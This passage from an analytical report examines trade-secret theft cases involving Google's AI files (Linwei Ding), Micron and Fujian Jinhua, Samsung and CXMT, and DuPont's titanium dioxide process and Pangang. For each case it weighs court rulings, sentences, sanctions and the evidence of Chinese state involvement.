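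The wording of the law gives the government some support because it prohibits unauthorised copying and downloading as well as taking. A new copy could arguably be a new offence even if the owner has already lost control of the information. Chhabria's other objection was harder to answer. He told prosecutors that they had not argued at trial that the December download was theft, so the jury cannot be said to have accepted that theory. The counts in the indictment also end in April 2023. Fondo said that prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial with "a few sentences".

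Ding's 2 December upload might have avoided the dispute over whether a person can steal the same files twice, because it involved additional material from Google's network. But none of the 14 counts covers that upload, and the indictment does not identify any trade secrets in it.

On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and refused a new trial. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Intent to benefit either was enough for the theft counts. Earlier in June, Chhabria had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

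Chhabria acquitted Ding on the espionage counts on 20 August. He wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, he wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to MLex's quotation from the order. Miller (2026) reported in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* that Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime.

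The distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it is debatable, because a customer usually benefits from what it buys, and the law covers a defendant who knows that a foreign government will benefit even if his aim is profit. If Ding had first copied the documents in November 2023, a jury might reasonably have convicted him on this evidence. The time between the uploads and the evidence of intent is a firmer basis for the acquittal.

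Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* applied the judge's words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" to the theft. The words fit Ding's business dealings better than his copying, which Google did not notice for more than a year and a half. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

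The case is weak evidence of state direction. A founder seeking money for an AI company in China has an obvious commercial reason to cite national policy and apply for public funds, whether or not an official has encouraged him. The known facts do show that a person with stolen technology could expect the Chinese state to be a customer and a source of support, which may encourage thefts that no one in government ordered.

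### The sentence and the appeal

Chhabria let Ding remain free until sentencing after finding that he was neither dangerous nor likely to flee. On 1 September 2026, he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay just over $189,000 in restitution.

Reports of Ding's fine conflict. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gave it as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gave it as $25,000. One figure probably has an extra or missing zero. Both amounts are far below the maximum.

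The prison term was also far below the maximum. It was about three times as long as Zhang's 120 days, but Zhang had pleaded guilty and helped prosecutors.

Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced an appeal against the acquittal.

### Sanctions on Zhisuan and its investors

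On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected to MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), two are venture funds that MiraclePlus manages, and one of those funds wholly owns the third. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreign parties involved in, or benefiting from, significant thefts of American trade secrets.

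The measures bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. Some transactions needed to wind down existing business may continue until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). For a venture capital firm that might want American investors, the restriction could cost more than Ding's fine and restitution combined.

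The department's case against MiraclePlus was based on its support for Zhisuan. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that Ding had told the programme about his experience with Google's internal technology and promoted his company's ability to reproduce Google's infrastructure in China, and that MiraclePlus had provided seed funding in exchange for a stake. An investor could have taken those claims as a description of his expertise, so they do not show that MiraclePlus knew he had copied files. Prosecutors had not charged MiraclePlus with a crime.

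The executive branch can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The sanctions also do not revive the espionage case, because the 2023 law covers commercial beneficiaries whether or not a foreign state is involved. Two months after Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, China Money Network described him as convicted of it.

China's commerce ministry objected the next day, calling the sanctions "egregious" and saying they severely harmed the rights of Chinese businesses (Tang, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). The protest is not evidence that Beijing was involved, because a government may defend its companies against foreign sanctions even if it had no part in what they did.

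### Other thefts from AI companies

Now that the espionage verdict has been overturned, no U.S. conviction for AI-related economic espionage appears to remain. Ding appears to be the only person so far convicted of stealing AI trade secrets from a developer of frontier models to benefit a Chinese company.

In a prominent civil case, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models and meant to take them to a new job at OpenAI. If xAI's account is right, Li and a rival company in the same state would have benefited. The allegations resemble Apple's complaints about departing employees.

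## Micron's memory designs and Fujian Jinhua

The theft from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, served a company project, whereas nobody has shown that an employer in China asked the Apple engineers or Linwei Ding to copy files. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, hired staff from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary to develop memory chips for Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit, a Chinese state-owned company. Two of the new employees brought Micron's confidential files to UMC and used them there. Taiwanese courts convicted both men. In the United States, UMC pleaded guilty, and a judge acquitted Jinhua after a trial.

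### Why a memory factory needs more than machines

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and phones, stores each bit of data as an electric charge in its own microscopic capacitor. To make it, a factory repeatedly adds thin layers of material to a disc of silicon, called a wafer, prints patterns on the layers and etches parts away. This takes hundreds of steps, each with its own machine settings, chemicals and timing. A poor setting early on may show up only when the finished chip fails a test, so engineers improve the process by running wafers, measuring the results and adjusting.

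A newcomer with enough money can buy chipmaking machines and take apart a competitor's chip, but taking it apart shows only the finished structure, not most of the settings used to make it. Even experienced manufacturers need years to develop a new generation of chips. TechSpot reported that Samsung spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, on one of its manufacturing processes.

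The 2018 indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al*, lists documents that recorded Micron's technical knowledge. One is a 233-page guide to Micron's 25-nanometre process, from the first step to the last. The number refers to the approximate size of a chip's smallest features, so smaller is more advanced. The guide to the 20-nanometre process ran to 302 pages, and the one for Micron's newest generation to 360. Spreadsheets gave the settings for implanting atoms in the silicon to form different transistors, and the distances engineers had to leave between parts of a chip to prevent interference.

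Another document, 260 pages long, explained why Micron had changed particular steps from one generation to the next. It may have been especially useful to a competitor, because a company with different machines cannot copy every setting and needs to know what each step is for.

### The partner company and its new employees

The Chinese government had made DRAM a national economic priority, and a few manufacturers in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan guarded the technology closely. State bodies set up Jinhua in Fujian province in February 2016 solely to design and make DRAM. Its factory complex in Jinjiang was a $6 billion project, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

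Jinhua planned to get its technology from UMC. Under a January 2016 agreement, UMC would develop a DRAM process, the two companies would own it jointly, and Jinhua would mass-produce the chips. Jinhua was to provide up to $300 million and allegedly paid UMC $400 million during development, according to *UMC and its high-ranking employees were found guilty* (2020), a law blog's summary of the first Taiwanese judgment. Taiwan's economics ministry approved the agreement in April 2016, so the project itself was neither secret nor illegal.

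But UMC was a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs, and had no advanced DRAM technology of its own. It had already hired Stephen Chen, the former president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, in September 2015. Chen helped negotiate the agreement with Jinhua, took charge of the DRAM project and recruited several former colleagues.

J. T. Ho copied manufacturing files from Micron's internal server to a personal hard drive. He resigned from Micron on 15 October 2015 and joined UMC three weeks later, before UMC and Jinhua had signed their agreement. He therefore did not take the files to fulfil an existing contract, although prosecutors alleged that UMC already intended to enter the Chinese DRAM business.

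Kenny Wang stayed at Micron until April 2016 and started at UMC almost immediately afterwards. Prosecutors alleged that he sent Ho confidential information from about December 2015, and that in his last weeks at Micron he downloaded more than 900 files to USB drives and a personal Google account. They said he also ran deletion software on his laptop and looked up news about the Chinese government's support for DRAM and UMC's work with Jinhua. In his exit interview he allegedly said he was leaving to work for his family's business, and signed a declaration that he had kept no company documents.

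### How UMC used the files

UMC's safeguards against stolen material worked until Chen, a senior executive, got round them. The company's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC later admitted that Chen then approved two "off network" laptops on which employees could open Micron's files without the department noticing.

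According to the first Taiwanese judgment, Wang gave Micron's design data to UMC's engineers in July and August 2016 on the instructions of Rong Le-tien, who managed the joint project. UMC admitted that Wang had used a file containing Micron's trade secrets to adjust its own design rules. The Taiwanese judges found that his information had saved UMC considerable time and cost. This is much better evidence that stolen information was used than exists in the Apple cases.

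American prosecutors alleged that the material spread further. They said UMC and Jinhua had filed five patents and a patent application, naming Ho as an inventor, that contained information matching or closely resembling Micron's. They also said Chen told a recruiting event in California in October 2016 that UMC had transferred its DRAM technology to Jinhua. UMC did not admit either allegation in its plea.

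Chinese officials attended the recruiting event, and the next day the mayors of Jinjiang and Quanzhou joined visits to three American chip-equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor. The trip shows how closely local government supported the project. But the officials may not have known that any of the technology was stolen, and the indictment did not charge them.

### The raid in Taiwan

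In February 2017 Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices and the homes of Ho and Wang, and found paper and electronic copies of Micron's trade secrets. According to the facts UMC admitted, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop as the search began. In the indictment, by contrast, a UMC employee told the two men to remove their devices. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. Someone had reformatted the hard drive of the other and hidden it. Chen became Jinhua's president that month.

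The indictment does not explain what prompted the search, which came about 16 months after Ho took his files. Detecting the theft probably took 16 months at most, and Micron may well have suspected something sooner, because investigators seldom search one company's offices for another's documents unless somebody has complained.

### The verdicts in Taiwan

The Taichung District Court convicted Ho, Wang, Rong and UMC in June 2020. It found that the three men knew their work would go to mainland China for mass production, which carries a heavier penalty under Taiwanese law. It also found that part of Ho's salary came from Jinhua. This is some of the most direct evidence linking Jinhua to the men who took the files, but Jinhua could have helped pay its partner's engineer without knowing how he did his job.

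The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court set the judgment aside on 27 January 2022 and imposed much lighter penalties, as TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022) reported. It acquitted Rong and gave Ho and Wang suspended sentences with community service. The court reduced their sentences for reasons other than doubt about the thefts: both men had pleaded guilty, neither had been to prison before, and UMC had settled with Micron, which no longer objected to leniency.

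Rong's case continued after his acquittal. In November 2024, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court issued *Criminal Ruling No. 33* (2024), an order that names Rong and UMC as co-defendants. Its case number is of the type used for retrials after a higher court sends a case back. The judges accepted that UMC's own DRAM design rules were a valuable trade secret and barred Rong and his lawyers from copying them. No result of the retrial appears to be public.

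| Defendant | Taiwan, June 2020 | Taiwan, January 2022 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. T. Ho | 5½ years in prison; NT$5 million fine | 1 year, suspended; NT$1 million fine | Charged; no verdict known |
| Kenny Wang | 4½ years in prison; NT$4 million fine | 6 months, suspended; NT$1 million fine | Charged; no verdict known |
| Rong Le-tien | 6½ years in prison; NT$6 million fine | Acquitted; retrial pending in November 2024 | Not charged |
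| UMC | NT$100 million fine | NT$20 million payment; co-defendant in the retrial | Guilty plea to one count; $60 million fine |
| Stephen Chen | Not among those sentenced | Not among those sentenced | Charged; no verdict known |
| Fujian Jinhua | Not among those sentenced | Not among those sentenced | Acquitted in February 2024 |

### UMC's guilty plea and the settlements

American prosecutors charged UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang with economic espionage and theft offences in 2018. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It accepted a $60 million fine and three years' probation, and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In exchange, prosecutors dropped the rest of the case against it, including the espionage conspiracy charge and the claims about patents and damages, according to EMSNow's *UMC and US Department of Justice reach Plea Agreement*.

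Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen said when he announced the plea that UMC had stolen the secrets "to enable China to achieve a strategic priority". UMC did not have to admit that motive to plead guilty to theft of trade secrets. The plea also did not test the prosecutors' estimate that the technology was worth between $400 million and $8.75 billion. The lower figure matches what Jinhua allegedly paid UMC, and President Trump used a figure close to the upper one in a 2019 speech to the United Nations.

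The companies also fought in civil court. Micron sued in California in 2017, and UMC won a patent case against Micron in China, as Clarke wrote in *UMC found guilty of stealing Micron DRAM secrets*. In November 2021 Micron and UMC announced that they would withdraw their complaints worldwide and that UMC would pay Micron an undisclosed sum. Micron later settled all its litigation with Jinhua too, on terms that are not public.

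### Jinhua's acquittal

Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua in San Francisco without a jury. On 27 February 2024 she acquitted the company of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, conspiracy to steal trade secrets and one count of economic espionage. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) and other reports give that date, but Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) dates the ruling one day later.

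Chesney gave her verdict orally, and her one-page written order does not include her reasons. The fullest account of them is one sentence in a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post. It said she had concluded that prosecutors failed to prove Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, which had allegedly reached it through UMC. That could mean she was not convinced that Jinhua had received the data, or not convinced that it knew the data was stolen.

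The arrangement between the companies made both points hard to prove. Jinhua had contracted with UMC, an established chipmaker, for a process that UMC was supposed to develop itself. The known copying took place at Micron and UMC, and Chen was a UMC executive at the time, so what he knew in 2016 could not automatically be attributed to Jinhua. UMC's guilty plea covered only its own conduct.

Jinhua would probably have benefited from Micron's secrets, since UMC used them in a product it was developing for Jinhua. That does not show that Jinhua's managers asked for the theft or knew about it. A buyer who wanted stolen technology would have an obvious reason to get it through a partner, but an honest buyer whose partner stole without its knowledge could look much the same from outside.

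### Jinhua after the 2018 export restriction

Before prosecutors announced the charges in November 2018, the US Commerce Department had put Jinhua on an export blacklist as a threat to national security. American companies could no longer sell it components, software or technology goods, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. That cut Jinhua off from three important suppliers, the equipment makers its delegation had visited two years earlier. UMC, its source of technology, also suspended their joint project, less than three years after Jinhua was founded.

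Little public information exists about what Jinhua has made since. In May 2026, Liu wrote in *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production* that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was widely regarded as the only Chinese DRAM maker to have achieved mass production. But Digitimes' *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market*, from November 2024, mentioned Jinhua among Chinese manufacturers expanding production of DDR4, an older type of DRAM. Both accounts could be true if Jinhua makes some chips, but too few for the industry to count as mass production.

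Digitimes also described Jinhua as having recently "emerged from US sanctions", which may refer only to the acquittal. The acquittal did not itself lift the export restriction. The Commerce Department decides that separately, and it does not appear to have announced a removal.

Jinhua's poor results are weak evidence that stolen process documents are useless, because the restriction came before the factory had a fair chance to use them. The case is better evidence that a recipient needs machines as well as documents, and that a government can withhold the machines even if it cannot recover the documents.

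### Samsung's process and CXMT

By comparison, CXMT, founded in 2016, did reach mass production. South Korean prosecutors say it did so with technology stolen from Samsung. They charged ten people in December 2025, five of whom were in custody, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. CXMT itself does not appear to have been charged.

Prosecutors described a hiring operation much like UMC's, except that CXMT ran it directly. According to Domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*, prosecutors said CXMT recruited a former Samsung executive in 2016 to lead its technology development, and he lured South Korean engineers with high salaries and incentives to hand over what they knew. One researcher who was about to leave Samsung allegedly copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, recording which equipment to use, in what order, and how to increase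 the share of working chips. CXMT's staff then allegedly used the notes to reconstruct the process.

Copying by hand is slow, but it leaves no download log or photograph. According to prosecutors, the method worked because the valuable part of the process was a long list of instructions and settings that a person could write down.

Prosecutors said CXMT's materials were a 98.2 per cent match for Samsung's. They said the company had also obtained technology from SK hynix, another South Korean memory maker, through a subcontractor in 2020 (VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). They estimated that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in revenue in 2024 alone. That estimate depends on how much CXMT would have sold without the stolen technology, which nobody can observe.

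A former Samsung employee named Kim received seven years in prison for his part in the first leak, according to Digitimes. *Just six years and four months for a memory technology leak* (Yoo, 2026) reported a shorter sentence, which may be Kim's after an appeal, or another defendant's. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reported that a South Korean court had described "Project Hefei", a plan named after CXMT's home city, in which a 620-step Samsung recipe was taken.

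The most direct testimony came from Jeon, an engineer who had spent almost three decades at Samsung before joining CXMT. He told a court that CXMT had relied on leaked technology to skip years of research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). CNews (2026) reported a seven-year sentence for him. *"100% Samsung's"* (Chae, 2026) reports that in September a former Samsung manager, probably the same man, admitted guilt for the first time on appeal and said that the process CXMT used was Samsung's. He was in a position to know. But a defendant who wants a shorter sentence has a reason to show remorse and tell prosecutors what they want to hear, so his statement is stronger when read alongside the documents.

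The chips did reach the market. According to Digitimes, CXMT's engineers tested and adapted Samsung's designs, and in 2023 the company became the fourth in the world to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM. That was about seven years after the first leak, longer than Samsung had needed to develop the process, but Samsung had decades of experience when it began and CXMT started from nothing. The stolen recipe probably saved CXMT a great deal of trial and error, but the company still had to build factories, train staff and get the process working on its own machines.

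CXMT had 8 per cent of the world DRAM market by the first quarter of 2026, up from 3 per cent a year earlier, according to TweakTown. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reported that CXMT's gross margin has since reached 85 per cent, up 71 percentage points in a year. Most of that jump came from soaring memory prices and from Samsung and Micron moving much of their capacity to specialised memory for AI data centres, which left room for a fourth supplier. Stolen technology may have helped CXMT enter the market in time to benefit, but it does not account for the size of the profits.

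## DuPont's pigment process and a Chinese state-owned buyer

Pangang Group, a steelmaker owned by the Chinese state, paid Walter Liew, a California businessman, to design factories for making titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, plastics and paper. Liew took the technology from DuPont, the American chemical company that led the industry. He hired people who had retired from DuPont years before, whereas UMC had hired engineers straight from Micron. A jury convicted Liew in 2014. Prosecutors dropped their case against Pangang in July 2026, six days after its trial opened.

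### Why the process was hard to copy

Titanium ore contains iron and other impurities, which the older sulfate process removes with sulphuric acid. In the chloride process, a plant heats the ore with carbon and chlorine gas to around 1,000°C, turning the titanium into titanium tetrachloride vapour. Operators condense and purify the tetrachloride, then react it with oxygen at a higher temperature:

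TiCl₄ + O₂ → TiO₂ + 2Cl₂

DuPont's process yields fine white pigment and chlorine that the plant can reuse. In *United States v. Liew*, the appeals court judge John Owens (2017) explained that the process needs less labour, costs less, produces less waste and makes a better pigment than the sulfate process.

This chemistry was public, but according to Owens, the "minute details and data" of DuPont's technology deserved protection. DuPont opened its first chloride plant in 1948 and had since learned to run plants on lower-grade ore. A 407-page document collected what its engineers knew, so that they could build a new plant without repeating the "same learning curve". Prosecutors argued that nobody could design such a plant from textbooks and patents.

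China relied on the sulfate process and imported more titanium dioxide than it exported. According to the indictment, as summarised by appeals court judge Daniel Collins (2025) in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*, the Chinese government publicly made chloride technology a scientific and economic priority in the 1990s, but DuPont was unwilling to sell or license it. According to Owens's account of the trial evidence, however, the Chinese government tried to buy the technology in the early 1990s and chose a process from the former Soviet Union after DuPont asked for $75 million. The obstacle at that point seems to have been the price.

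### The banquet and the contracts

In 1991 Liew, an American citizen trained as an electrical engineer, attended a banquet where senior Chinese officials thanked him for providing "key technologies" to China. The secretary general of the State Council gave him "directives" about what else he could contribute. Liew later received a list of key tasks that described chloride titanium dioxide as "one of the more important projects".

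The list is better evidence of official encouragement than anything in the Apple, Google or Micron cases. But it named a technology that China wanted without specifying how to get it, and Liew could have tried to license or develop one. The indictment went further, alleging that officials had given Liew the task of obtaining DuPont's technology, according to Collins (2021) in *United States v. Pangang Group*.

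In 2004, thirteen years after the banquet, Liew was still looking for a buyer. He wrote to Pangang's chairman that Liew's company had "mastery of the complete DuPont way" of making the pigment. He added that DuPont's technology was "absolutely not transferable", but that his own raised no intellectual property issues. These claims are hard to reconcile, and they gave Pangang a reason to ask where Liew's technology had come from.

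In November 2005 Pangang agreed to pay Liew's company $6.18 million to convert an existing plant to the chloride process. In May 2009 it signed a $17.8 million contract for a new factory in Chongqing that was to produce 100,000 tons a year. According to Sidley, prosecutors valued all Liew's contracts with the Pangang companies between 1998 and 2011 at roughly $28 million. That is less than 40 per cent of what DuPont had asked for a licence in the early 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation.

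Pangang hired two consulting firms to review the Chongqing project. In 2009 they reported that the technology had come from DuPont's Edgemoor plant in Delaware and advised Pangang to consult lawyers "to avoid any possible delays", but work continued. No comparable warning to a Chinese recipient is known in the other cases.

Prosecutors also alleged that Pangang had arranged for unidentified hackers to break into DuPont's computers and steal information about the same process, but no court has ruled on that allegation. If it is true, Pangang was using Liew and the hackers at the same time.

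### What the retired engineers supplied

Liew met Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, a chemical engineer, in 1997. Maegerle had worked at DuPont from 1956 to 1991 and knew about its plant at Kuan Yin in Taiwan, which had a newer design that could use lower-grade ore. When they retired, both men certified that they had returned all confidential material, and promised not to disclose DuPont's secrets without permission.

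They supplied documents and advice. The charges covered four documents, including a drawing of the equipment that reacts the tetrachloride with oxygen, a flow sheet and the 407-page collection of DuPont's experience. Spitler gave Liew a sheet of reference figures to check his own numbers against, and Liew took notes of their conversations. Liew paid Maegerle $370,000 between 2004 and 2011, a little over 1 per cent of the value of the Pangang contracts.

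None of the seven to ten employees Liew hired for the 2005 project had worked with titanium dioxide, so Maegerle served as the in-house expert. But he called himself "an oxidizer man, not a chlorinator man", meaning that he knew the second stage of the process rather than the first.

The judge told jurors that personal skills and talents are not trade secrets. A retired engineer who brought no papers and only answered questions would have been harder to convict, even if his advice was worth more to the buyer than a drawing. An employee who memorises a method is also harder to convict.

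### How DuPont found out

Network logs, which Apple and Google could examine after they became suspicious, would have been little help to DuPont, since Maegerle had left in 1991 and there is no sign that Liew had a source still working there. In 2009 DuPont learned that Liew's company might be using DuPont information. In August 2010 an anonymous letter accused Liew and John Liu, an employee of Liew's who also worked for the oil company Chevron, of having "embezzled DuPont technology and sold it to China". DuPont alerted Chevron, which questioned Liu and searched his work computer.

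On 30 March 2011 a DuPont investigator visited Liu's house while Liew and his wife, Christina, were there for dinner. Liew hid in the basement. DuPont sued the following month, and Liew asked employees to erase DuPont-related files from his company's servers. He also told an investigator that if he had wanted DuPont's technology he "would have hired former DuPont employees", but did not mention that he had hired two.

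FBI agents later found material on the process in a safe deposit box, at Liew's and Maegerle's homes and at the company's offices. The material included a binder of notes labelled "Tim".

The detection lag is hard to measure because nobody has established when the documents left DuPont. DuPont first became suspicious roughly four years after the 2005 contract and eleven years after the earliest contract prosecutors alleged. If Maegerle took material with him when he retired, the lag was about 18 years.

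### Liew's convictions and appeal

After a seven-week trial, jurors convicted Liew in March 2014 on every count they considered. The economic espionage counts were for conspiracy and attempt, which do not require a real trade secret. But jurors also convicted him of possessing and passing on stolen trade secrets, and found that all four documents were trade secrets. His defence was that he had developed the technology from patents, textbooks and articles, but the evidence showed that he had searched for patents only after DuPont sued.

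The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals And Company Found Guilty Of Conspiracy To Sell Trade Secrets* called the verdict the first federal jury conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. The Los Angeles Times' *California man sentenced to 15 years for corporate spying on DuPont* (2014) claimed more narrowly that Liew and Maegerle were the first people a jury had convicted of economic espionage. But according to the Justice Department's list of verdicts, Maegerle was convicted of theft of trade secrets and obstruction, not economic espionage.

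Judge Jeffrey White sentenced Liew to 15 years in prison. DuPont put the cost of the stolen secrets at "hundreds of millions of dollars" but could not calculate its lost profits, while the defence said the loss was zero or negligible. White instead used Liew's earnings of $28 million, or $22.5 million after expenses.

In May 2017 the appeals court upheld all eight of Liew's convictions under the Act but reversed two for obstructing DuPont's lawsuit. Liew had been convicted of witness tampering for telling Liu not to name the former DuPont employees, but Owens compared this to advice many defence lawyers would give. The court also ordered White to review the FBI's rough notes of its interviews with Spitler, who had died the week he was due to sign a plea agreement. Spitler's lawyer said DuPont itself had shipped Spitler the boxes of documents he later sold to Liew, and that Spitler had thought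 them worthless.

White resentenced Liew to 12 years in October 2018, according to a court order published by FindLaw. Liew later asked for early release because of Covid-19, and White reduced his sentence further in June 2020, according to *U.S. v. Liew* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By then, Liew was due to leave prison that November.

| Defendant | Outcome |
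|---|---|
| Walter Liew | Convicted by a jury; 15 years, cut to 12 after the appeal and reduced again in 2020 |
| USA Performance Technology, Liew's company | Convicted by a jury; five years' probation |
| Robert Maegerle | Convicted by a jury; 30 months in prison |
| Christina Liew | Pleaded guilty to conspiring to tamper with evidence; three years' probation |
| Tze Chao, a former DuPont employee | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit economic espionage |
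| Hou Shengdong, a Pangang manager | Charged; still a fugitive in 2014 |
| Four Pangang companies | Charged in 2012; charges dismissed with prejudice in 2026 |

### Bringing a state-owned company to court

Prosecutors charged Pangang and three of its subsidiaries in 2012, but could not proceed until they had summoned the companies to court. Under the federal rules of the time, delivering the papers to a Pangang affiliate in the United States was not enough. The companies' lawyers argued, repeatedly and successfully, that prosecutors had not properly summoned them. A rule change in December 2016, made partly because of this case, let prosecutors try again. The companies pleaded not guilty in September 2018.

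The Pangang companies then claimed the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. Prosecutors had alleged in the indictment that Pangang was controlled by the government agency that oversees China's state-owned companies. The companies accepted that allegation for the purposes of their motion and argued that it put them outside the court's jurisdiction.

The appeals court rejected the claim twice. In 2021 it held that the immunity statute protects a company of this kind only if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares, which the indictment did not show. In a 2023 case about a Turkish bank, the Supreme Court then ruled that the statute does not apply to criminal cases. That left immunity under common law, the rules judges developed through earlier decisions.

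Collins explained in 2025 that under those rules, immunity depends on what a company does and not just on who owns it. In 1952 a court gave the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company immunity because Britain had set it up to secure fuel for the navy. In an earlier case, a Swiss coal importer received no immunity, although the Swiss government appointed some of its directors. Pangang had not shown that it did anything comparable to the work of a government agency.

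A company can therefore be close enough to the state that stealing on its behalf counts as economic espionage, but still be too commercial to claim immunity. Ritti (2026), in *US espionage prosecution of China's Pangang Group collapses, but caselaw endures*, suggested the case may be remembered more for this precedent than for its abrupt end.

### The dismissal

The trial opened on 7 July 2026 and was due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. On 13 July prosecutors moved to dismiss the charges with prejudice, without giving a reason, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed the same day. Manuel Medrano, a former federal prosecutor, called the move "unprecedented and anomalous" in Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026).

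The midtrial dismissal has several possible explanations, none of them established. Some of the events were 35 years old, Spitler was dead, and Maegerle had been 78 when he was convicted. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026) reports that Ryan, a lawyer, commented on a late disclosure by the government, so prosecutors may have had a problem with evidence they owed the defence. Sidley noted that the Justice Department's priorities in cases involving China had changed.

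The dismissal leaves Liew's convictions in place and, unlike Fujian Jinhua's acquittal, is not a finding that prosecutors failed to prove their case. The convictions establish that Liew sold DuPont's secrets, but not what Pangang knew, because the company was not a defendant at his trial and its lawyers could not challenge the witnesses.

The consultants' report is strong evidence that Pangang knew by 2009 whose technology it was buying, but weaker evidence that Pangang knew the technology was stolen, because Liew had told the company he was free to sell it. At least some of Pangang's managers probably knew it was stolen or chose not to ask.

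### What Pangang built

The Chongqing factory appears never to have produced pigment. At Liew's sentencing in 2014, DuPont said nobody had yet used the stolen technology. Around the end of 2015, analysts at the research firm CCM wrote that Pangang's 100,000-ton project had "ended up with nothing" (Newswire, *Pangang New Chloride-Grade Project*). Pangang had just announced a much smaller investment of $17.2 million in experimental oxidation equipment to make 15,000 tons a year. Oxidation was the stage Maegerle knew best, so his help may not have been enough. In February 2020, Pangang was still preparing to expand beyond 15,000 tons and had only recently finished verifying the main technologies, according to Asian Metal's *Pangang Vanadium & Titanium* (2020).

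Another Chinese company, Henan Billion, moved faster than Pangang, using a process that the American coatings company PPG had willingly provided since 2012. Henan Billion began operating a chloride plant in November 2015. Polymers Paint Colour Journal put the plant's capacity at 100,000 tons a year, the same as Pangang had planned for Chongqing.

The comparison is an imperfect test of stolen designs against licensed ones, because three other things could each have stopped a technically sound project. Pangang faced criminal charges from 2012. Claims Journal's *China's Inaction Gives Technology Thieves a Shield* (2013) reported that DuPont had asked the Chinese authorities to block use of its secrets. Pigment prices also slumped later.

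Still, the result fits Liew's own notes. After talking to Spitler, he wrote that a plant would fail without people experienced in starting it up and maintaining it, "even with the best technology with stolen prints". Newer Chinese producers have also needed such practical work. Bengbu Guotai, which opened an 80,000-ton chloride line in 2025, spent months on adjustments and trial production before output was stable, according to SunSirs' *China Adds New Titanium Dioxide Capacity* (2025).

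## Aircraft engines and officers of China's Ministry of State Security

In the aviation cases, an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) went looking for the engineers, whereas Walter Liew had to find a state-owned buyer for DuPont's process himself. The officer, Yanjun Xu, worked for the ministry's branch in Jiangsu province and sought technology from American and European aircraft companies from 2013 to 2018. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. Prosecutors have also charged two of his colleagues, a group of hackers and two employees of a French engine maker, none of whom appears to have stood trial.

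### Paid talks and copied computers

Most of the detail about Xu comes from his trial, which Judge Davis (2024) summarised in the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Yanjun Xu*. Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in the Jiangsu bureau responsible for science and technology intelligence. His job was to obtain foreign military and commercial aviation technology.

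Xu and his colleagues invited foreign specialists to China to give talks to local engineers. Xu generally chose people with connections to China, paid for their travel and gave them more money after the talk. He often called himself Qu Hui and posed as a director of a provincial science association. His targets included employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran.

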